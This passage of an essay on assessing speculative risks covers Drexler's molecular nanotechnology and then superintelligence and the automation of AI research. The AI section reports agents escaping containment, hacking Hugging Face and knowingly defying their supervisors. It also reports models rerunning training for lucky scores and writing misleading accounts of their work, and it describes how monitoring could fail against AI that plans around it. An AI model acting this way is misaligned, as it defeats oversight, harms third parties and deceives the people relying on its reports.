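Drexler came to picture the equipment as a desktop "nanofactory". He expected it to be very productive because small parts can move back and forth extremely fast. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gives Drexler's estimates that an arm of 4 million atoms could place about a million molecules a second and that a factory could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes).

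Nobody knows how to build the first such arm directly. Drexler suggested starting with molecules that assemble themselves in solution, such as designed proteins. Engineers would use those to make simple molecular machines, then use these machines to build more precise ones.

His best evidence that any of this is possible is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins. A ribosome follows a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies, so molecular machinery can build large molecules to order. However, ribosomes work in water and make only chains of amino acids, which fold into shape afterwards. They also insert a wrong amino acid about once in every 1,000 to 10,000. The ribosome is good evidence for some kind of molecular manufacturing, but weaker evidence for a dry, rigid factory that makes diamond parts.

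### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley made two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a chemical reaction involves several neighbouring atoms at once. A machine would need a finger for each of them, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would not fit in the space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it, so the machine could not release it.

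The two men later debated this in letters to *Chemical & Engineering News*, which Rudy Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes also carry out precise chemistry without fingers.

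Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do the job, but he wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon, steel or most of the other materials modern technology needs. If Drexler meant to do without water, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler had the stronger argument against Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Industry already grows diamond and semiconductors from hot gases, and chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little water. In a letter the following June, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim.

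Smalley's final objection, in the letter that ended the exchange, was stronger. Drexler had argued, citing his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different molecules or positions. Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said they would usually react in the wrong way. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Even when calculations show that a reaction is plausible, only experiments can show how often it goes wrong, and Drexler had none for the machines he described.

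### Heat and random motion

The physicist Richard Jones raised different difficulties in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. At the scale of molecules, heat keeps everything shaking. In a liquid, surrounding molecules also bombard a small machine from all sides, and surfaces that touch tend to stick. Cells exploit these conditions. Their parts drift together at random, stick in the right places and work by changing shape, whereas Drexler's gears and bearings would have to resist the shaking and sticking.

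A simple formula gives the size of the shaking. For an arm of stiffness s at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant, the typical displacement of the tip is

x = √(kT / s)

At room temperature, the thermal energy kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This would shake an arm with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre by about 0.013 nanometres, a twelfth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. At 0.1 newtons per metre, the arm would move by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the atom next to its target. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials such as diamond, and why he thought a factory could tolerate heat.

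Heat would still cause errors, and more of them as the machinery warmed up. Freitas cites Drexler's own figures for a force sensor 10 nanometres across, which would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% at about 230°C and 16% at about 730°C. A factory could repeat measurements and discard faulty parts, but each check would slow it down. Stiffness also would not stop surfaces from sticking together.

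Jones thought Drexler's approach was the least likely way to achieve advanced nanotechnology, though he did not think it broke any physical law. His reasons were that it worked against the conditions that cells exploit and that no industry had the experience or commercial incentive to develop it. That judgement puts the technology at the third of the four stages, where someone has proposed a route and specialists dispute it.

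### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

Drexler meant grey goo as a worst case. If a machine can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

The machines would be extremely small. Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated that the simplest one able to feed on living things would contain about 70 million atoms, so 69 billion of them would weigh about a tenth of a milligram. The population would have to double about 109 times to turn all the carbon in living things into machines, which would take 30 hours.

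Doubling can't continue at that pace unless every machine has raw materials, energy and somewhere to release its heat. The fastest bacteria already divide every 15 to 20 minutes, close to Drexler's 1,000 seconds, without consuming the world. Freitas worked out how several limits would slow the machines.

A shortage of raw material could slow the machines' copying. Drexler's designs needed far more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that rate, a machine designed to copy itself in 17 minutes would take more than 11 hours, so it would not make even one copy in ten hours. A different design might need less sulphur. Wind would take about a month to spread the machines across the Earth from a single release point, but an attacker could shorten this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 places.

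Heat is the hardest limit to avoid, and it can be estimated in four steps:

1. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules of waste heat.
2. The world contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting all of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules.
3. The Earth loses heat faster only when it gets warmer. A rise of 4°C would allow it to radiate about 10¹⁶ extra joules a second.
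4. Dividing the total by that rate gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

The table applies each limit separately to the conversion of all living matter.

| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---:|
| Copies every 100 seconds, with no other limit | 3 hours |
| Copies every 1,000 seconds, with no other limit | 30 hours |
| Copies every 1,000 seconds, slowed 41 times by lack of sulphur | 52 days |
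| Waste heat, with the Earth 4°C warmer | 20 months |
| Waste heat, with the Earth's surface at the boiling point of water | About 2 weeks |
| Waste heat, with the Earth 4°C warmer and machines 1,000 times more efficient | 14 hours |

Freitas concluded that satellites could detect the heat early enough for people to respond. He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort. His analysis is good evidence against the popular idea that a laboratory spill could quickly destroy the world.

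Freitas's analysis is less reassuring about a deliberate attack. In one of his scenarios, solar-powered machines float in the air and copy themselves using carbon dioxide. They would block 1% of sunlight after nearly two days and almost all of it three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might find the machines sooner, but they would still have to be removed. Freitas proposed catching them with nets carried by tiny defensive robots, 88 kilograms of which would have to be ready at each of a million sites. Only people who already had mature molecular nanotechnology could make such robots. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) conceded that defences would take significant effort to develop. Bostrom's "period of vulnerability" would last until they had been developed.

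### What the experts concluded

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering held a workshop in 2003 as part of a study for the government. Many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The academies discussed grey goo in an annex to their full report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), and found no scientific evidence that anyone would be able to build it in the foreseeable future. They thought research on the health effects of existing nanoparticles was much more urgent.

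The academies still proposed that the government's chief scientific adviser set up a group to look for safety, ethical and regulatory problems in new technologies as early as possible. Their position was close to the middle view, because they rejected one imagined danger but supported a general watch for others.

At the request of the US Congress, a National Research Council committee studied whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was feasible, and it reported in 2006. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but thought nobody could reliably predict which reactions would work, how fast they would run or how many errors they would produce. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. This was more useful to a risk assessor than a plain "impossible", because the committee identified what was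 unknown and how researchers might find it out.

The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked into the subject in 2014 and 2015. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who moves atoms with microscopes, said the technology was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials. He expected severe engineering problems and thought any danger was very distant. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reports little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

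Open Philanthropy did not make the risk a priority. That decision is weak evidence about the danger itself, because the funder called its work a "shallow investigation". Researchers typically stop such overviews after a fixed amount of time, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. The funder was also choosing where to spend its next grant rather than deciding what belongs on a list of threats.

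These experts were all sceptical, but for different reasons. Many at the British workshop thought self-replicating robots were impossible, Jones thought Drexler's approach was possible but unpromising, and the American committee thought its performance was unpredictable. An assessor who recorded only that "most experts doubt it" would leave out these differences.

There are also reasons to discount the scepticism somewhat. Moriarty told GiveWell that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive criticism of it. A writer in The New Atlantis (2004) went further, claiming that no critic had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. Some critics also stood to gain from dismissing the speculation, just as Nordmann suspected its promoters of gaining from it. Smalley, for example, was a leading advocate of public spending on nanotechnology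 and believed that frightening speculation threatened support for it.

None of this shows that Drexler was right, since a proposal can go unrefuted because few people have tried to refute it. The sensible response was an independent review. Drexler asked Smalley to support one in 2003, and Altmann, who worried about the military uses, also wanted one. The American committee partly provided it in 2006.

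### Weapons without grey goo

Drexler stopped treating grey goo as the main worry. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. The Institute of Physics announced it under the title *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that a factory with its parts fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of independent robots, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway machine requires. He called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and said the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology.

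A factory of this kind could still make another factory, but it would sit on a desk and need people to supply power and purified chemicals, so it could not escape and feed on a forest. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix listed what else grey goo would need, including a miniature factory that could move, a way to harvest and process raw material, and a computer in every machine. He thought weapons would become a danger long before anyone achieved all of that.

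His main fear was that a country could invent new weapons, such as a mosquito-sized machine that delivers poison, and produce them in enormous numbers. He pointed out that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month. If each weighed 10 kilograms and took 100 million joules per kilogram to make (the figure Freitas used), a billion would need 10¹⁸ joules, less than 0.2% of a year's world energy supply. The last day of doubling would use nearly a third of the world's energy for that day, so growth would slow towards the end. But energy would not prevent a country from building an arsenal very quickly.

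Phoenix thought attack would be much easier than defence, so a country that expected its rival to get the technology first might strike before the rival was ready. He also thought a government could develop the technology secretly in as little as ten years. It might hire competent but little-known scientists to avoid the kind of noticeable gap in journal publications that alerted Flyorov in 1942.

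Rejecting grey goo therefore did not rule out the danger from weapons. Jones doubted that anyone could design an artificial organism better adapted to the Earth than natural life, but a weapons factory doesn't have to compete with bacteria. The objection that grey goo has no practical use doesn't apply to the factory either, since armed forces would obviously want cheap weapons. Smalley's doubts about reliable reactions and the problems of heat and sticking do apply, because the factory would also have to position molecules accurately. An assessor should therefore list the two dangers separately, and can note under grey goo that it would need a further set of inventions that few people have reason to pursue.

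### Adding up the effects of an unbuilt technology

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to assess the whole technology despite the doubts about feasibility. (This is Seth Baum, not the journalist who introduced Drexler's debate with Smalley.) They asked whether society would be better or worse off if it arrived, and wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

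| Term | What it covers | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| G | General material wealth | Moderately large benefit |
| ε | The environment | Very large benefit, mainly from cheap solar power and carbon removal |
| M | Military affairs | Large benefit from nuclear disarmament and large harm from rogue actors |
| Σ | Other surveillance | Unclear |
| A | Artificial intelligence | Harm, possibly large, because faster computers could speed up AI |
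| S | Space travel | Large benefit, but not urgent |
| X | Everything else | Unknown |

Umbrello and Baum did not quantify any term because they considered each one too complex and ambiguous. They also left out how one sector might affect another. They tentatively concluded that the technology would do more good than harm, mainly because it might largely solve climate change. They warned that this conclusion could reverse if the risks from rogue actors or AI turned out to be large.

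The sum shows which judgements the verdict depends on, and two of them are now dated. In 2018 Umbrello and Baum wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in many countries, so molecular nanotechnology would have less to add. They also considered the danger from AI more speculative than climate change, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Both changes make their positive verdict less secure.

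They were more optimistic than Phoenix about weapons. They argued that states increasingly prefer precise weapons to very destructive ones, and that cheap precise weapons might persuade nuclear powers to disarm. They also doubted that an arms race was inevitable, since only about ten countries had ever built nuclear weapons. That comparison is weak, because nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large plants, and a nanofactory, as proposed, would need neither.

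A net total is useful for deciding whether to fund the research, which was Umbrello and Baum's question, but it is less suitable for a threat list. Cleaner energy would not make a nanotechnological attack any less deadly, so an assessor has to record the possible catastrophe even if the technology would do good on average. The total also assumes that the technology exists. To turn it into a risk estimate, an assessor would have to account for the probability that anyone can build it, which is disputed.

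### What result would settle the matter

Scientists have been able to move individual atoms for decades, and IBM has used the extremely sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to draw its logo at the nanoscale. Researchers mostly slide atoms across a flat surface, though they have also swapped a tin atom on a microscope's tip for a silicon atom in a surface. But Moriarty said in 2014 that nobody had built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling every atom's path. He thought it might be possible to build very small objects slowly in about 30 years, and a nanofactory only later. Self-assembly is faster, but researchers had little idea how to get from structures 20 nanometres across to structures of a millimetre.

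Ten years later, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still described the technology as in its early stages, with applications mostly in specialised fields. It also criticised the literature as dominated by older, speculative papers that take too little account of recent advances or practical limits.

AI has sped up one part of the route. In 2003 Drexler named protein engineering among the fields that would lead to molecular manufacturing, and scientists can now use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Better proteins could help engineers make the first simple machines in solution, but they do not show that anyone can get from those machines to a rigid factory.

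AI could matter more by doing the research itself. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests that automated research might shorten development significantly. It also reports that the researcher Ben Snodin guessed a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle and a 4–5% chance that it arrives by 2040. Snodin stressed that the second guess was unstable. AI has improved greatly since Moriarty and Snodin made their estimates, so assessors should review the technology more often than those estimates alone would suggest.

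The most informative experiment would measure errors. If building a machine takes N steps and each goes wrong with probability p, the chance of a perfect machine is

(1 − p)ᴺ

Freitas's simplest machine has 70 million atoms. Placing them one at a time with an even chance of making no mistakes requires an error rate of about one in 100 million. Ribosomes make mistakes at least 10,000 times as often. Engineers could accept a higher rate if they tested parts and included spares, as Drexler planned, but they would first need to know the rate.

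A convincing demonstration would therefore require several independent laboratories to build the same three-dimensional object from a few thousand strongly bonded atoms. They would need to position each piece mechanically, use a variety of reactions and publish their error rates. Success would answer Smalley's objection that the list of reliable reactions is very short. It would not prove that a nanofactory could work, because the machine would still have to make its own parts quickly enough to be useful.

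Assessors should nevertheless move the technology to a ranked list at that point, without waiting for a machine that can copy one of its own arms, because by then production might grow too fast for anyone to prepare. If Phoenix was right that a government could finish developing the technology in ten years, a body that reviews the subject every three years and takes two more to decide could leave as few as five years for building defences.

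No single failed experiment could show that the technology is impossible, because another tool or reaction might still work. The slow progress so far is weak evidence against it, since Phoenix estimated in 2014 that the world spent only about $1 million a year on the work, excluding any secret programmes. Assessors would have better grounds for removing the entry if well-funded laboratories tried the most promising reactions for years and could not reduce the error rates.

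## Artificial superintelligence: from thought experiment to a subject of legislation

Nobody has built an artificial superintelligence, but companies already sell AI systems that can do some of what a superintelligence would do, and each generation does more. Antimatter bombs and nanofactories have no such precursors. Superintelligence is therefore at the last of the four stages, partly demonstrated and advancing, and assessors can measure things that earlier writers could only argue about. It may still never arrive, because AI might stop improving or keep improving only at certain kinds of work.

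### From a 1965 paper to government reports

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would more likely than not build such a machine by the end of the century, probably using a very large artificial neural network. He was wrong about the date, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

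Bostrom included badly programmed superintelligence in his 2002 list of existential risks and wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. In the book, he argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off.

Governments took up the subject much later. The British summit of 2023 led to an international scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. In 2025 the European Union listed "loss of control" as a systemic risk in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the code also lists cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Officials can assess loss of control without deciding whether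 a machine could surpass people at everything, which may be why they have found it easier to adopt than superintelligence.

Good and Bostrom could infer some dangers from the definition of a superintelligent machine, but not how engineers would build capable AI or which abilities would come first. In Bostrom's 2002 example, the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator takes its instructions too literally. The systems of 2026 usually interpret requests as people intend but sometimes do something else. That summer, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

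### Strong at proofs, weaker at invention

AI now solves mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, and a computer checked the proof. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Models can also complete much longer practical tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

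Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can improve AI, and researchers have started to test that directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

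GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and both wrote misleading accounts of their work. The test covered only one discovery, and the standard was high because Epoch chose a published success, while many human ideas for new methods also fail. The result is still good evidence that these models could not reliably do the inventive part of AI research by themselves.

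*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much stronger performance on a narrower skill. In the study, 20 models and 24 human experts directed experiments on eight AI research problems. A separate AI wrote the code for everyone, so the test measured judgement about what to try and what to conclude. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with that computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much.

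The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but the quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months throughout. An assessor could therefore report either a sharp acceleration or none from the same experiment, depending on which measure they used.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored quickly and clearly, and did not test whether a model could pick a problem worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this result does not show that people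 would have been more inventive under the same conditions.

The two studies are compatible. The best model can choose experiments more efficiently than specialists when someone supplies a problem and a way to score the answers, but models did badly when they had to come up with an important new method.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may greatly accelerate research while still needing human help. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but warned that AI could gain this ability sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

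The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

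The researcher Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has really doubled:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and better software. Computing power has not grown any faster, so software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
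2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power).
3. With no extra computing power for experiments, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the figure today may be about 10.

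Anthropic employees informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence, because in a 2025 METR trial programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The calculation is also sensitive to the overall acceleration it starts from. An acceleration of 1.4 instead of 2 gives only about three times as much labour before the allowance for harder discoveries.

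Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which each improvement speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that nothing else, such as computing power for experiments, becomes a bottleneck. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement. METR's access to the private data is a reason to take the finding seriously, but outsiders can't check the most important part.

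AI companies have adopted the kind of triggers that the middle view recommends. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have passed an early-warning threshold. According to FutureSearch, Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of the company's thresholds for AI research.

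These triggers are much more specific than the UN's "when necessary". Their weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether it has reached that threshold.

### Why the remaining gap is hard to measure

A system could prove theorems that no mathematician can and still fall short of superintelligence because it was poor at choosing a research programme or running an organisation. Success in mathematics is a limited guide to those skills because computers can check proofs, so developers can give a model a vast number of problems and reward it for correct answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy, and cautioned that other work might not have sped up as much.

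Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tried to include more tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

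Tests of judgement are slow and expensive because experts have to read and score the answers. Experts may also disagree, and it can take years to find out whether a research direction was good. They might mark down a model whose judgement was better than theirs because they did not understand its ideas. Tests also go out of date. By the time Epoch finished its study, newer models had probably learned about the human invention from their training data, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have discovered it themselves.

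One alternative is to test AI on ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. Another is to divide an AI company's work into tasks. Epoch identified more than sixty and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. The list shows where people are still needed, but the ratings are Epoch's own opinions, and one unautomated task could hold up all the others.

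Assessors also have to consider that AI could be dangerous before it surpasses people at everything. A system that could automate AI research might soon help create the abilities it lacked, and one with several serious weaknesses might still be able to evade human control.

### Scenario, forecast or prohibition

Official and expert bodies now discuss superintelligence openly, but they make different kinds of claims about it. The second International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, treats loss of control as a scenario. It explains how this could happen and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is.

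The UN Scientific Panel on AI took a similar approach in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, on three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI has a goal that its developers did not intend, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. Bengio said the Hugging Face attack had met all three. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. This approach is useful for an entry on an unbuilt technology because it separates what happened in an incident from what might happen with more capable systems.

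The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories, who included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, didn't have to forecast when superintelligence would arrive, because leading companies had already said they intended to build it. A draft bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the statement among the reasons to halt construction of new data centres, and Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that March.

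Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to their summary, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

Their definition is much broader than the usual one. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance and capabilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most writers require superintelligence to far exceed the best humans. Under the broader definition, a court might decide that some current models already qualify. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That part is closer to the danger, but nobody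 has a safe and reliable test for it. Western governments made a similar objection to the Soviet proposal on new weapons in the 1970s.

China's ruling party has also taken up the subject. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay says that advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and it presents an intelligence explosion that could endanger humanity's survival as a scenario to guard against.

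The dated forecasts come mainly from individual researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, put their benchmark results into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast of their own. A date that moves by a year and a half because of one benchmark is too unstable for a risk register.

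### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known alternative to these views is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades and under human control. They reject superintelligence as a guide to policy.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns how slowly people adopt new technology. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to change the buildings' layout and how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it accounted for at most 3.5%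 of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people became powerful by building tools and institutions, not because their brains improved, and that people can use AI as another tool. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good software at forecasting or persuasion, where chance and other people's resistance limit what anyone can achieve. They think organisations can control even very capable AI with familiar methods, such as restricting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it down.

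Finally, they worry that policies designed for superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards. They prefer resilience, meaning defences, such as better cybersecurity, that limit the damage whatever AI turns out to do. Some sceptics would instead change the priorities within AI safety. Chin cites a paper that recommends spending on narrowly brilliant "savant software" and peripheral systems before hypothetical superintelligence.

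Recent research partly supports the sceptics. Their newsletter's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kapoor told reporters in November that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

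Members of the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, even in medicine and law. Since the METR assessment, critics have had a stronger reply, which is that slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not prevent an AI company from immediately using its newest model for AI research, the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that METR mostly measured tasks with clear solutions, and that a company may double its benchmark progress without doubling what its models can do in practice.

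The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. The UN panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which fits the view that familiar safeguards can work. But it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. Permission limits and monitoring would be much less reliable against a system that understood them and planned around them.

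In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do almost everything people can do, and that an AI with such abilities, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and when developers will build one. On present evidence, the sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated superintelligence or fully automated AI research, but their expectation of slow change looks weaker than it did in 2025.

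### Does this vindicate early listing?

Supporters of listing can fairly claim superintelligence as a success. Good and Bostrom named it when nobody knew how to build anything like it, and legislators are now trying to ban it. METR, Epoch, and Jaffe and Sherburn are measuring whether AI can speed up the development of better AI, a process Good identified in 1965.

One success proves little about the method, however, because a long enough list will contain some by luck. Suppose someone lists ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of advancing greatly within 25 years. The chance that at least one does is

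1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To judge how well someone chose the risks on a list, an assessor would also have to count the technologies that made little or no progress. Antimatter weapons have hardly advanced, and no one has yet demonstrated the steps in molecular nanotechnology that its critics doubted. Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology above superintelligence in 2002, so later history supports his decision to list both more than it supports his ranking.

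Early attention may also have hastened the danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, with getting many people interested in building advanced AI. This is some evidence that naming a dangerous technology encourages people to pursue it, although rising computing power and commercial demand would probably have attracted companies anyway.

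The case of AI therefore supports naming a technology in a risk assessment before it exists, when someone can explain how it would become dangerous and what progress towards it would look like. But it does not make grey goo or antimatter bombs any more likely.

### What would change each side's mind

Sceptics should reconsider if an AI, without human direction, repeatedly chose an important research problem, invented a new method and convinced independent specialists of the method's value. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its test. If a model matched several human discoveries it had never seen, the claim that AI only optimises what people have already defined would be hard to defend. Sceptics should also take notice if the acceleration appeared at several companies and on work without clear answers.

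The case for expecting superintelligence soon would weaken if progress at the leading companies returned to its earlier pace for a year or more while they kept adding computing power and using AI for research. That would suggest that some bottleneck mattered more than researchers' labour. The case would also weaken if models kept setting records in mathematics but stopped improving at choosing problems and designing useful tests.

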